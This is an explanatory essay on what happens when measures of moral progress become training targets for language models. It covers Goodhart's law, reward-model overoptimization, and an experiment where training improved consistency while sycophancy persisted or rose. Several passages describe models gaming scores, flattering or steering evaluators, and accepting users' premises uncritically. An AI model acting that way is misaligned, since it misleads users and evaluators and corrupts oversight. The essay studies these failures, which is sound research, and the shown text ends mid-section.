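# What happens when proxies for moral progress become training targets

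## Which scores stand in for moral progress, and how could a model be trained on them?

Moral progress is improvement in moral beliefs or practices, as distinct from mere change. The standard example is the abolition of slavery, which had lasted for millennia before Britain, the United States and Brazil outlawed it in the nineteenth century. Hardly anyone now thinks that preferring abolition to slavery is a matter of taste. Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, distinguish progress from change using the example of a patient who regains weight. The patient has changed, but a change is progress only if the later state is better overall than the earlier one.

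Philosophers disagree about what counts as moral progress. Some count any morally welcome change. Others, as Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey *Moral progress*, count only changes that people bring about by using their moral capacities, so a tyrant's death from cancer would be welcome but wouldn't count. Murder rates in Europe have fallen since about 1450, apparently because states got better at keeping the peace and not because people's moral beliefs improved. The narrower sense matters more for AI systems, since a test of a system's moral views can measure beliefs and reasoning but not a society's conduct. Beliefs can change without conduct changing to match. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, Western societies increasingly accept that animals' interests count, but most people there still eat factory-farmed products.

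A language model learns from present-day text and from people's ratings of its answers, so it picks up present-day moral blind spots and may then reinforce them in the people who consult it. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang et al., 2024) calls the long-run danger value lock-in. A model built this way in 1700 would presumably have treated slavery as normal. To avoid the modern equivalent, researchers need AI systems whose moral views can improve on current opinion, and a way to tell whether a new view is better or merely different.

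### Why nobody can score moral progress directly

According to *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA), calling a change progress requires a criterion and evidence that the change met it. For abolition, there is plenty of evidence, but the criterion is a problem.

Moral realists hold that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, and that abolition was partly the discovery of one. Pragmatists such as Philip Kitcher deny that there is any fixed standard to discover. They think progress means getting better at finding and solving the problems of living together. Relativists such as Jesse Prinz go further. Prinz argues that a society which changes its values has undergone a "moral conversion", which looks like progress afterwards only because its members judge the change by their new values. He allows that abolition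 may have been an improvement in some other respect, such as well-being or consistency, but denies that it was a move to morally better values.

Self-approval is a problem even for someone who rejects relativism. If present views set the standard, the present will come out ahead whatever those views are. The philosopher Charles Larmore calls narratives of progress instruments of "self-congratulation". The philosopher Dale Jamieson proposed an index of progress that includes the abolition of war and slavery, the reduction of poverty and respect for animals, but he conceded that it would be hard to defend against the charge of ethnocentrism. People also err in the other direction. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig et al., 2026) reviews evidence that people consistently believe earlier generations were kinder and more honest, although decades of repeated surveys show no such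 decline. That mistake is about how people behaved, while self-congratulation is about which norms were right, so there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

Some proposed measures of moral progress count something that can be identified without a moral standard. The best known is Peter Singer's "expanding circle", in which morality improves as concern spreads from family and tribe to all humans and then to animals. Another proposal counts it as progress when morality declares more actions wrong. Musschenga and Meynen point out that such criteria are easy to apply. But they can also score progress as decline. Sauer and colleagues list cases where progress meant dropping a moral rule, including the condemnation of homosexuality, interracial marriage and lending at interest, and a count of moral prohibitions would score each of these changes as a decline.

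So researchers fall back on proxies, measurable scores used in place of a goal they cannot measure. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) explain the appeal of preferences as a proxy: many moral notions are hard to formalize and measure, whereas social scientists have well-established methods for measuring preferences and engineers have techniques for training on them. Dale and Saad add that the approach being tractable does not guarantee that it is correct.

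### The four scores

A coherence score measures how well one system's judgments fit together across related questions, rewordings and orders of presentation. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave a model two short descriptions of wrongs and asked for the number of the worse one, showing every pair in both orders. If the model ranks lying as worse than theft, and theft as worse than promise-breaking, it should also rank lying as worse than promise-breaking. Another version of the score counts changed verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) rewrote dilemmas without changing the underlying conflict and collected 129,156 judgments from four models. Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, and retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. The models changed their verdicts 4–13% of the time when asked the same thing again, so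 noise accounts for most of the 7.5% but not most of the 24.3%.

The case for coherence is that people sometimes improve their morals by repairing an inconsistency. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell argue that this kind of reasoning, in which people notice a clash between what they feel and what they believe, played a crucial role in the gay rights revolution. But people can repair an inconsistency by giving up either side. A slaveholder who believed that all people deserve liberty could resolve the conflict by freeing his slaves or by deciding that they were not fully people.

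An endorsement score measures how far evaluators, human or AI, approve of a judgment or of a change of view. For instance, if a hundred people read a model's argument that some farming practice is wrong, the score is the share who agree. The best reason to care about this score comes from Kitcher, who holds that a moral solution is justified if everyone affected would endorse it in an ideal conversation, with full information and mutual sympathy. Real panels fall well short of this ideal because they are small, they rely on what the researcher tells them, and the people with most at stake may be missing. For example, a panel of Liverpool merchants in 1750 could have unanimously approved a defence of the slave trade.

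A convergence score measures how far judgments agree across separate runs, models, people or starting points. A researcher might put one dilemma to ten models and count how many give the most common answer. Agreement among independent witnesses is good evidence in a courtroom, and Michael Huemer makes a similar argument about history. Slavery, torture, war and colonialism all declined over recent centuries, and he infers from this coherent shift that the liberal values behind it are true. Other philosophers reply that liberal morality spreads because it offers safety and makes cooperation easier, and that it would have these benefits whether or not it was true.

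The value of a convergence score therefore depends mostly on whether the agreeing views were formed independently. Dale and Saad use a thought experiment in which you learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be correct, but you have lost your reason for holding it. If ten people took the same pill, their agreement would add no evidence. Language models learn from heavily overlapping text, so their agreement may reflect shared errors, which do not average out because they go in the same direction. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) includes both the hope that agreement between human and AI views could teach people something about the nature of ethics and the worry that an AI system built on realist assumptions may mistake bias for moral fact.

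The fourth score, retrodiction, measures how well a method predicts past moral changes using only data from before they happened. A researcher could restrict a method to texts from before 1750 and check whether it predicts the condemnation of slavery. Qiu and colleagues built a benchmark along these lines. It is hard to keep later knowledge out of such a test. Yakura and colleagues note that telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date does not reliably remove the later knowledge. They instead used Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text published before 1930. Its developers avoided using modern AI tools to read the scanned pages, because those tools can insert modern facts into old documents.

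It is reasonable to test any forecasting method on past cases, and one that would have predicted abolition deserves some trust about what comes next. But the method predicts change, and someone in the present still has to decide which changes were improvements, so Larmore's objection applies again to the choice of test cases.

### How a score becomes a target

All of this describes measurement after training. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) contrasts such benchmarks with Constitutional AI, a method in which developers build written principles into the training itself. Developers could also build any of the four scores into training.

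The most direct route is reinforcement learning. A model produces outputs, each output gets a numerical reward, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-reward outputs become more likely. After many repetitions the model has drifted toward whatever earned the reward, and it makes no difference whether that was what the developers had in mind. Turning the scores into rewards is not difficult:

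- for coherence, reward the model when its verdict stays the same after the two situations swap places
- for endorsement, reward it when an evaluator approves
- for convergence, reward it for matching the majority answer of other models
- for retrodiction, reward it when a model restricted to old texts gives the answers of a later century.

Human evaluators are too slow and expensive to supply all the rewards that such training needs, so developers often use an AI judge. This is a language model that takes an answer and grading instructions and returns a mark, for example from 0 to 5. An endorsement score then measures the judge's approval, including any errors in its grading.

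Developers can also use a score to filter training data. They generate many answers, discard the ones that score badly and train the model on the rest. The score then determines which answers the model learns from, even though the model never receives a reward.

The least visible way to train on a score is to select models by it. A developer trains several versions of a model and keeps the one that scores highest. This applies optimization pressure, meaning that it pushes the outcome toward a higher score, even though the developer can truthfully say that the score played no part in training. The pressure builds up if the developer chooses every release this way. Public rankings extend this selection to whole methods. Qiu and colleagues opened a leaderboard for their benchmark and invited others to submit algorithms, which is a normal way to encourage research but also selects for whatever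 the benchmark rewards.

### Goodhart's law

Economists met this problem before AI researchers did. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had the most stable past relationship to incomes and prices. By 1975, many of those relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the oil shock and other disturbances could explain some of this, but that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

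Goodhart was then an adviser at the Bank of England. His paper of that year, which Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart* identifies as *Problems of monetary management*, contains the remark that became Goodhart's law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and had only limited evidence for it. The version most people now quote comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on audits of British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

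In Goodhart's account, the people being controlled change their behaviour to meet the target. The authorities who set the target also want to show success, so they may be lenient about manipulation they notice. A company that has announced a rising moral score for its model would have the same incentive.

The central banks had sensibly checked that their measures worked, but this showed only that the measures were good while nobody optimized them, not that they would stay good once somebody did. In the test with pairs of wrongs, if a model that wasn't trained on the test ranks the wrongs consistently, that is at least mild evidence of an underlying moral view. A model trained to pass could learn to pick whichever description is longer. Its rankings would never run in a circle or depend on the order of presentation, but they would have nothing to do with morality.

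It is unclear whether moral scores track moral progress even before models are trained on them. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate AI moral reasoning, argues that existing tests capture what models appear to value, not whether they can apply a principle to a particular case. Also, a central bank that hit its money target could still look up the inflation rate and see that something had gone wrong, but there is no comparable figure for moral progress. The best available substitute is to track another quality that should improve if the model's judgment has really improved.

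*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train a model on moral argument, with rewards that came from the model itself. In highly ambiguous cases, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% after, a large improvement in coherence. The researchers also measured moral sycophancy, defined here as siding with each party to a conflict when that party tells the story. It barely changed, falling from 45.3% to 44.0%.

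## Why does a score stop tracking its goal when it is optimized?

Goodhart noticed that measures fail as targets, but he did not describe a mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways optimization can break the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy.

### Four types of failure

Regressional failure comes from noise in the score. Suppose a developer asks a small panel to rate a thousand moral arguments and keeps the one with the highest rating. That argument is probably good, but its raters were probably also generous, so its quality is lower than its rating. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable, because picking the highest score on any inexact measure also selects for errors that raise the score.

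In extremal failure, optimization pushes the score into a range where its earlier relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, among ordinary answers to moral dilemmas, the more consistent ones may well come from models with a more settled view, but the most consistent policy is to answer "both options are acceptable" every time. This failure can happen because researchers learned the relationship from too narrow a range of cases, or because the relationship itself changes at a boundary, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can measure and the readings come out too low.

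Causal failure happens when someone raises the score without improving the thing that made it informative. Two careful reasoners often agree because both have worked through the same considerations. A developer who trains one model to copy another's answers gets the agreement without the reasoning. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters test scores, which doesn't change what the students have learned.

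Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. The organizers of a retrodiction benchmark want methods that can predict moral change, while the teams that enter want to rank highly. A team knows that abolition happened, so it can try fifty versions of its method and submit the one that best predicts abolition from early texts. Manheim and Garrabrant call failures that incentives create "cobra effects", after a story from colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. The second party could also be the model, if it has learned aims that differ from the developer's and can tell how it is graded.

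Each of the four moral scores can fail in more than one of these ways. For example, an endorsement score contains rater noise, and a model can learn to flatter the raters.

### What noise costs

Let G be the true moral quality of an argument, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The score M is G plus an error. The error is independent of G and, like G, follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For an argument that scores m, the expected quality is

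E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)).

An argument that scores 4 therefore has an expected quality of 4 × 1/(1 + 1) = 2, because quality and error vary equally and so each accounts for half of the score on average. If the error had a variance of 4, the expected quality would be 4 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.8.

The score is higher than the argument's true quality, but choosing the argument was still a good decision. Its expected quality is two standard deviations above average, and the chance that it is worse than average is about 0.2%. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* credits Scott Garrabrant with observing that picking the highest score is still the best strategy in a case like this. Simple noise makes a developer overestimate progress without making optimization harmful.

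Averaging over more raters does not remove an error they all share. Suppose the error has two independent parts, each with a variance of 1. One part differs from rater to rater, and the other is a bias that everyone in the culture has. With a single rater, an argument that scores 4 has an expected quality of 1.33. With a hundred raters, the individual part almost disappears and the expected quality rises to 1.99, but adding more raters from that culture cannot raise it above 2.

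Errors can also be larger for some candidates than for others. In Arbital's example, an agent chooses among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them are typically off by $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and the estimates are typically off by $100. The agent will choose one of the bad actions about nine times in ten, because the highest estimate is usually for one of the actions it knows least about. This is a particular problem for moral progress because a real advance on current opinion is likely to be unfamiliar, and raters presumably find unfamiliar moral claims harder to judge.

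### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are a standard example, since a single day can outweigh years of ordinary trading. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the effect of strong optimization depends heavily on the tail of the error. If the error is independent and light-tailed, a very high score usually reflects both high quality and a large error. If the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score is more likely to come from one enormous error, so it reveals almost nothing about quality.

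In the earlier example, the error could be normal or follow a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails. G is unchanged, and both errors have a variance of 3. At a score of 4, the expected quality is about 1 in both cases. At a score of 20, it is 5 with normal error but only 0.2 with heavy-tailed error, so in the heavy-tailed case a developer would do better to pick the argument that scored 4.

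Developers usually try to limit such problems by penalizing KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the original model's. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely when the score's error has a heavy tail, a failure they call catastrophic Goodhart. Suppose one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. If training raises that share to one in a hundred, the average score goes up by about 10 or more, while the KL divergence is only about 0.15. A model could get the same gain with less divergence by producing larger errors less often. In the limit, the average score rises without bound while the divergence shrinks to zero, and the answers are no better than before training.

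They also checked whether real reward models, which supply the score in training, have heavy tails. They tested two open models on 30,000 random sequences of text and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for adversarial inputs found nothing extreme enough to exploit in this way. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it doesn't rule the problem out.

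Most moral scores, such as a panel's approval rate, an agreement rate or a mark from 0 to 5, have a maximum. This should protect them from the catastrophic version, which can't happen when the reward is bounded. But a maximum doesn't protect against errors whose size depends on quality. A score might measure very good and very bad arguments exactly but be noisy for middling ones. Its errors would average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores would go to middling arguments that it overrated by chance. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why training against light-tailed reward models still goes wrong in practice.

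*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) reviews mathematical results on how optimizing a score affects the goal. These results depend on the error, which is the difference between the score and the goal. In the cases that mathematicians have studied, optimization stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, and becomes useless or harmful as the error's tail gets heavier. A developer could in principle compare the two tails to work out how far it is safe to optimize, but nobody can measure the error's tail without measuring the goal. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers cannot tell in advance where optimization will stop being useful.

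### The overoptimization curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports the classic experiment on how far a score can be optimized before it stops tracking its goal. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. Its score, the "gold" reward, served as the goal. The proxies were smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained to imitate the larger model's choices between pairs of answers.

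Gao and colleagues optimized language models against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. With both methods the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the gold reward R:

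- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly the goal improves at first and β how quickly the improvement wears off. Both depend on the proxy's size and on how much data it was trained on. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it held when they later extended n to 60,000.

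Independent, normally distributed noise cannot produce this curve, because under such noise the goal's expected value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal failure, in which training leads the model to write answers unlike any the proxy learned from. For instance, if longer answers were better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. In their experiments, a KL penalty did no more than stop the process earlier. They expected no adversarial failure because their GPT-3-series models were too weak for it. They warned that their formulas might break down for more capable models, and today's models are far more capable.

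*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that train directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for the goal. Dropping the reward model therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their mathematical model, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimization cannot increase this gain and may do harm. The predicted dependence on data closely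 fit their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter model as the goal and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Returns to data diminish steeply, since going from the smallest to the largest of these datasets raises √log M by only 40%. A developer with a few thousand human moral judgments can therefore optimize only a little before the gains stop, and collecting more judgments would raise that limit slowly.

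All these experiments used a model's preferences as the goal, and the prompts were mostly general requests, such as coding questions. The experiments show what happens when a proxy copies a rater imperfectly. Gao and colleagues point out a second gap, between what raters choose and what people actually want, which their set-up could not capture. Moral progress involves a similar gap, between what raters approve of and what is morally better. The experiments did not measure this gap, and because of it, even a proxy that copied raters perfectly could train a model to do the wrong thing.

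### When maximizing a proxy does harm

A proxy may also fail because it leaves something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can tell a machine to maximize only some of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all increase indefinitely. They prove that if the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

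Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If each attribute is 5, the total is 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, the system raises each of those to about 7.1 and lets the other two fall to 0. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total falls from 20 to 14.1.

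Something similar could happen to a model that answers moral questions in a few hundred words. Suppose the developer rewards consistency and approval but also wants the model to consider people whom no rater represents. Discussing those people takes up space that the model could use to win over the raters, so training would push it to leave those people out. But the analogy depends on the qualities competing, and moral qualities don't always compete. For example, an answer can become more consistent without becoming less fair.

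Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which optimization eventually does arbitrarily large harm. Roughly, the condition is that nobody can keep raising or lowering any attribute forever without running out of resources or making things worse than some given level. In the forthcoming paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem guarantees harm only if the attributes missing from the proxy can fall far enough. In one of Neth's examples, value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. Starting from 2 of each, maximizing the proxy raises total value from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below zero. Starting from 3 of each, it lowers total value from 6 to about 4.25. The condition is too strong because it excludes any view that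 limits how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail on such views too.

Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing would have. The condition seems plausible for moral scores. If current models give some weight to people outside the rating panel, and losing all of that weight would outweigh any gain in approval, then maximizing approval is harmful. But the result applies only in the long run, so a developer can't use it to predict whether next month's training run will do harm, and the early part of the run may well be beneficial.

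Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed, outcome-based objective causes catastrophe. To avoid this, its designers would have to convey an impractical amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is harmless, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives good results. Results therefore again improve and then worsen, this time as capability increases. The theorem has less bearing on a model that only answers questions, because such a model has fewer ways to affect the world.

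### The condition behind each moral score

None of these results shows a developer how far to trust a particular moral score, because they all refer to a goal that nobody can measure. A more practical approach is to ask what makes each score informative. Each score is evidence of better moral judgment only under a certain condition, and training on the score can break that condition. The list below is a synthesis and does not come from any of the papers above.

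- **Coherence** is evidence if the model forms its judgments separately, and not if training has taught it to make them match.
- **Endorsement** is evidence if the system does not steer its evaluators. Approval shows something about an argument when people judge the argument, and much less when the system has learned what pleases them or has hidden what would change their minds.
- **Convergence** is evidence if the reasoners are independent. Training that rewards agreement makes them dependent, and a model that learns to match the majority may end up giving the popular answer whatever the question.
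- **Retrodiction** is evidence if nobody used the history to fit the method. A method that predicts abolition after its designers have tuned it on abolition has passed no test.

Breaking one of these conditions is usually what Manheim and Garrabrant call a causal or adversarial failure. The score still goes up, but for a new reason, so it is no longer evidence of whether the model's moral judgment has improved, stayed the same or declined. The conditions can also fail by degrees, since a model may steer its evaluators a little or a lot. Researchers can investigate these conditions directly. For example, they don't need a theory of moral progress to check whether a model tells different evaluators different things.

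### Is there a true goal to diverge from?

Everything so far assumes a real goal, G, that the score can drift away from. Charlie Steiner rejects this assumption in a series of posts called *Reducing Goodhart*. In the last post, *Goodhart*, he argues that people are physical systems with no unique set of "True Values". To work out what someone wants, an observer has to choose a model of that person, and several models may fit the facts equally well. Where the models differ, there may be no fact about which one is right.

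Steiner calls the usual picture, in which human values are a tiny target and any miss is disastrous, Absolute Goodhart. He would replace it with Relative Goodhart, in which we can only compare one set of inferred values with another. The mathematical arguments still hold, but they now show how different reasonable interpretations of our values diverge under strong optimization.

The objection is less damaging than it may seem, partly because the models don't need a precise true value. Neth points out that Actual Balance requires only that some states of the world are better than others, and the ranking can have gaps. Steiner himself accepts that the ordinary picture works well in easy cases, where people are wrong about what a target will produce. He mentions dolphins that are rewarded for each piece of rubbish they collect and learn to tear it into smaller pieces. A model that always judges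 the wrong with the longer description to be worse is also an easy case, since no sensible account of human values would count that as moral insight.

The objection has more force in hard cases, such as how much weight to give the interests of insects. If reasonable interpretations of our values disagree there, a developer cannot say that a high-scoring answer has missed the truth about what we value. Steiner's view still allows the complaints that a system has interpreted people in a way they would reject, settled disagreements between interpretations in a way they dislike, or pushed the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to attribute preferences to people at all. A moral realist can also accept everything Steiner says about human preferences and still hold that the score can miss a moral truth, because Steiner's argument is about what people want, not what is right.

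The four conditions don't depend on how this dispute turns out. The system either manipulated the panel or didn't, even if there is no truth about insects for the panel to find.

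## What happens when a model is trained to be coherent?

People often improve their moral views by noticing that two of them conflict. The best-known account of this process is reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher John Rawls introduced in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with judgments about particular cases, such as "it was wrong to jail her without a trial", and general principles, such as "the state should treat everyone alike". When a judgment and a principle conflict, the person revises one of them, and continues until everything fits. Neither automatically takes priority, so which one they revise depends on how firm the judgment is and how well supported the principle is.

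Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe a more everyday version of consistency reasoning that needs no general principles. One person points out that another treats two similar cases differently and asks what the relevant difference is. For example, someone who opposes same-sex marriage because it can't produce children has to explain why infertile couples may marry. If there is no good answer, one of the two judgments should change. Campbell and Kumar credit consistency reasoning with a large part in the gay rights revolution.

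Coherence is an attractive training target because a developer can check it without a theory of morality. Contradictory judgments can't all be right, so the best moral view is presumably consistent, but many terrible moral views are consistent too.

### Two ways to repair an inconsistency

Both of the slaveholder's ways to resolve the inconsistency had advocates. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, called on the United States to live up to its declaration that all men are created equal. In 1861 Alexander Stephens, the vice president of the Confederacy, said that the founders had been wrong about the equality of races and that the new government rested on the opposite idea.

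A coherence score doesn't distinguish between these repairs, as the measure in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (Huntsman, 2025) shows. Each pair of related claims gets a weight between −1, if the claims conflict, and 1, if they support each other. A person accepts some claims and rejects the rest. Coherence is minus the sum of the weights of all pairs in which one claim is accepted and the other rejected. Accepting only one of two conflicting claims therefore raises the score, and accepting only one of two supporting claims lowers it.

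Take three claims about migrant farm workers:

- E: everyone's interests count equally
- W: the law should protect migrant farm workers as it protects everyone else
- X: the law may ignore migrant farm workers' interests.

E and W support each other (weight 1), while X conflicts with both (weight −1 each). Someone who affirms equality but ignores the workers accepts E and X.

| Position | Accepts | Rejects | Coherence |
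|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | E, X | W | 0 |
| Include the workers | E, W | X | 2 |
| Drop the principle | X | E, W | 2 |

The tie would occur in any example, because swapping everything a person accepts with everything they reject leaves the same pairs split and so never changes the score.

If the score doesn't favor either repair, the outcome may depend on which one is easier to reach. Suppose a model accepts the principle E and also twenty judgments about particular cases, each of which ignores the workers. The twenty judgments support one another, and each conflicts with E. The model's coherence score starts at 0. Dropping E raises it to 20 in one step. Reversing all twenty judgments would also give 20, but reversing only one lowers the score to −18, because that judgment now conflicts with the other nineteen. A search that changes one answer at a time and keeps only improvements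 would therefore drop E. In moral reform, people often do the opposite and give up many comfortable judgments to keep one principle.

Huntsman breaks such ties with facts from outside the argument. One of his examples is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. In a "doll test", psychologists had found that many Black children preferred white dolls, which gave the court independent evidence that segregation harmed them. The claims about harm are then accepted, along with whatever coheres with them. Where no such facts exist, Huntsman leaves the choice to a human. Facts only settle factual disputes, though, and the doll test would not have persuaded someone who thought harm to Black children didn't matter.

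### When coherence is evidence of truth

Philosophers have studied mathematically whether coherent beliefs are more likely to be true. The main works are *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and *Against Coherence* (2005) by Erik Olsson. Coherence raises the probability of truth only if the individual judgments are at least partly reliable and formed independently.

The simplest case is one in which several judgments agree. Let h be the probability, before anyone judges, that some practice is wrong. Each judgment condemns the practice with probability p if it is wrong and q if it isn't, and the judgments are independent once the truth is fixed. If all n judgments condemn it, then

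P(wrong | n condemnations) = h·pⁿ / (h·pⁿ + (1 − h)·qⁿ).

With h = 0.2, p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, a single condemnation raises the probability from 20% to 27%, and five raise it to 65%, so agreement is substantial evidence even among poor judges. If the judges are no better than chance, so that p = q, the probability stays at 20% however many of them agree. If four of the five copied the first, the probability is 27%, the same as with a single condemnation.

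Bovens and Hartmann, and separately Olsson, also proved that no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of claims is more likely to be true, even when both conditions hold and other things are equal.

The philosopher Richard Brandt raised a similar objection to reflective equilibrium in 1979, arguing that making beliefs fit together does not justify them unless some were already credible. Rawls had tried to provide credible beliefs by starting from considered judgments, which people make calmly, with good information and nothing to gain. A language model's judgments are probably credible on everyday cases such as theft and cruelty, but less credible where most of its training text shares a prejudice. They are also not very independent of one another, since they all come from the same network and the same text, and training for coherence makes them even less independent.

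### An experiment with moral arguments

The most direct evidence on moral judgment comes from *Consistency Is Not Validity*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in October 2026. Their experiment used a small open model, Gemma-4 4B, and they hoped that learning to argue well about moral questions would also teach it to judge well.

A larger model first extracted 185 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and wrote each one as a set of logical formulas. A logic solver then confirmed that in 156 of them a person could fulfil either duty but not both, which left no easy compromise. The researchers paired each of these with five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and asked the model to resolve the dilemma using the assigned theory.

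For each of the resulting 780 prompts, the model wrote eight arguments and then judged a tournament between them. It compared all 28 pairs in both orders, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie. Reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to write the kinds of argument that won. The model was a reasonably good judge when tested on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated. When it preferred the same argument in both orders, it agreed with the human raters 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% of the time where the raters' preference was strongest.

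The researchers then ran tests that were not used in training. They counted changed verdicts, measured moral sycophancy, and used 1,391 posts from people seeking advice to check how often the model accepted the user's framing of a problem without question. They also asked the model to pick the moral of a fable from five options. For comparison, they gave the untrained model four well-chosen examples in its prompt.

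| Test | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – |

Training made the model more decisive. Hedged or indirect advice fell from 25.5% of replies to 6.2%, and the model's arguments used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "although" less. *Consistency Is Not Validity* suggests that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will use whatever premise is most readily available, which is usually the user's. The researchers did not test this explanation. Relying on the user's premises would be a bad trait in an adviser, especially because sycophantic advice makes users less willing to repair their conflicts.

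The last column of the table suggests that this kind of consistency is easy to produce. Four examples reduced the verdict changes more than training did, and even four randomly chosen examples reduced them to 4.3%, while acceptance of the user's framing rose to 81.4%. The consistency also didn't extend to judging other people's arguments, where the trained model's preference changed with their order 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training.

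The training rewarded argument quality and did not directly reward giving the same verdict twice. The experiment therefore shows that consistency can improve a great deal while judgment stays flat or gets slightly worse, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer rewarded consistency itself. The losses were small, and the researchers trained only one small model, once for each of three set-ups. Both variants of the main set-up kept the gain in consistency and were a few points more sycophantic than the main model. The framing result is the weakest because the model scored its own answers. A larger judge confirmed the increase but put the figures at 54.3% and 58.6%, so only the direction is reliable. Picking the moral of a fable may also test reading as much as moral judgment.

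### Any feature can be consistent

Other researchers have made coherence the objective itself. Their original aim was to find out what a model knows when people can't check its answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a signal of truth in a model's internal activity. The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. It then trains a small classifier to assign a probability to each copy, p₊ and p₋, by minimizing

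[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalizes giving both a probability near one half. The hope was that few features inside a model other than truth would fit this pattern.

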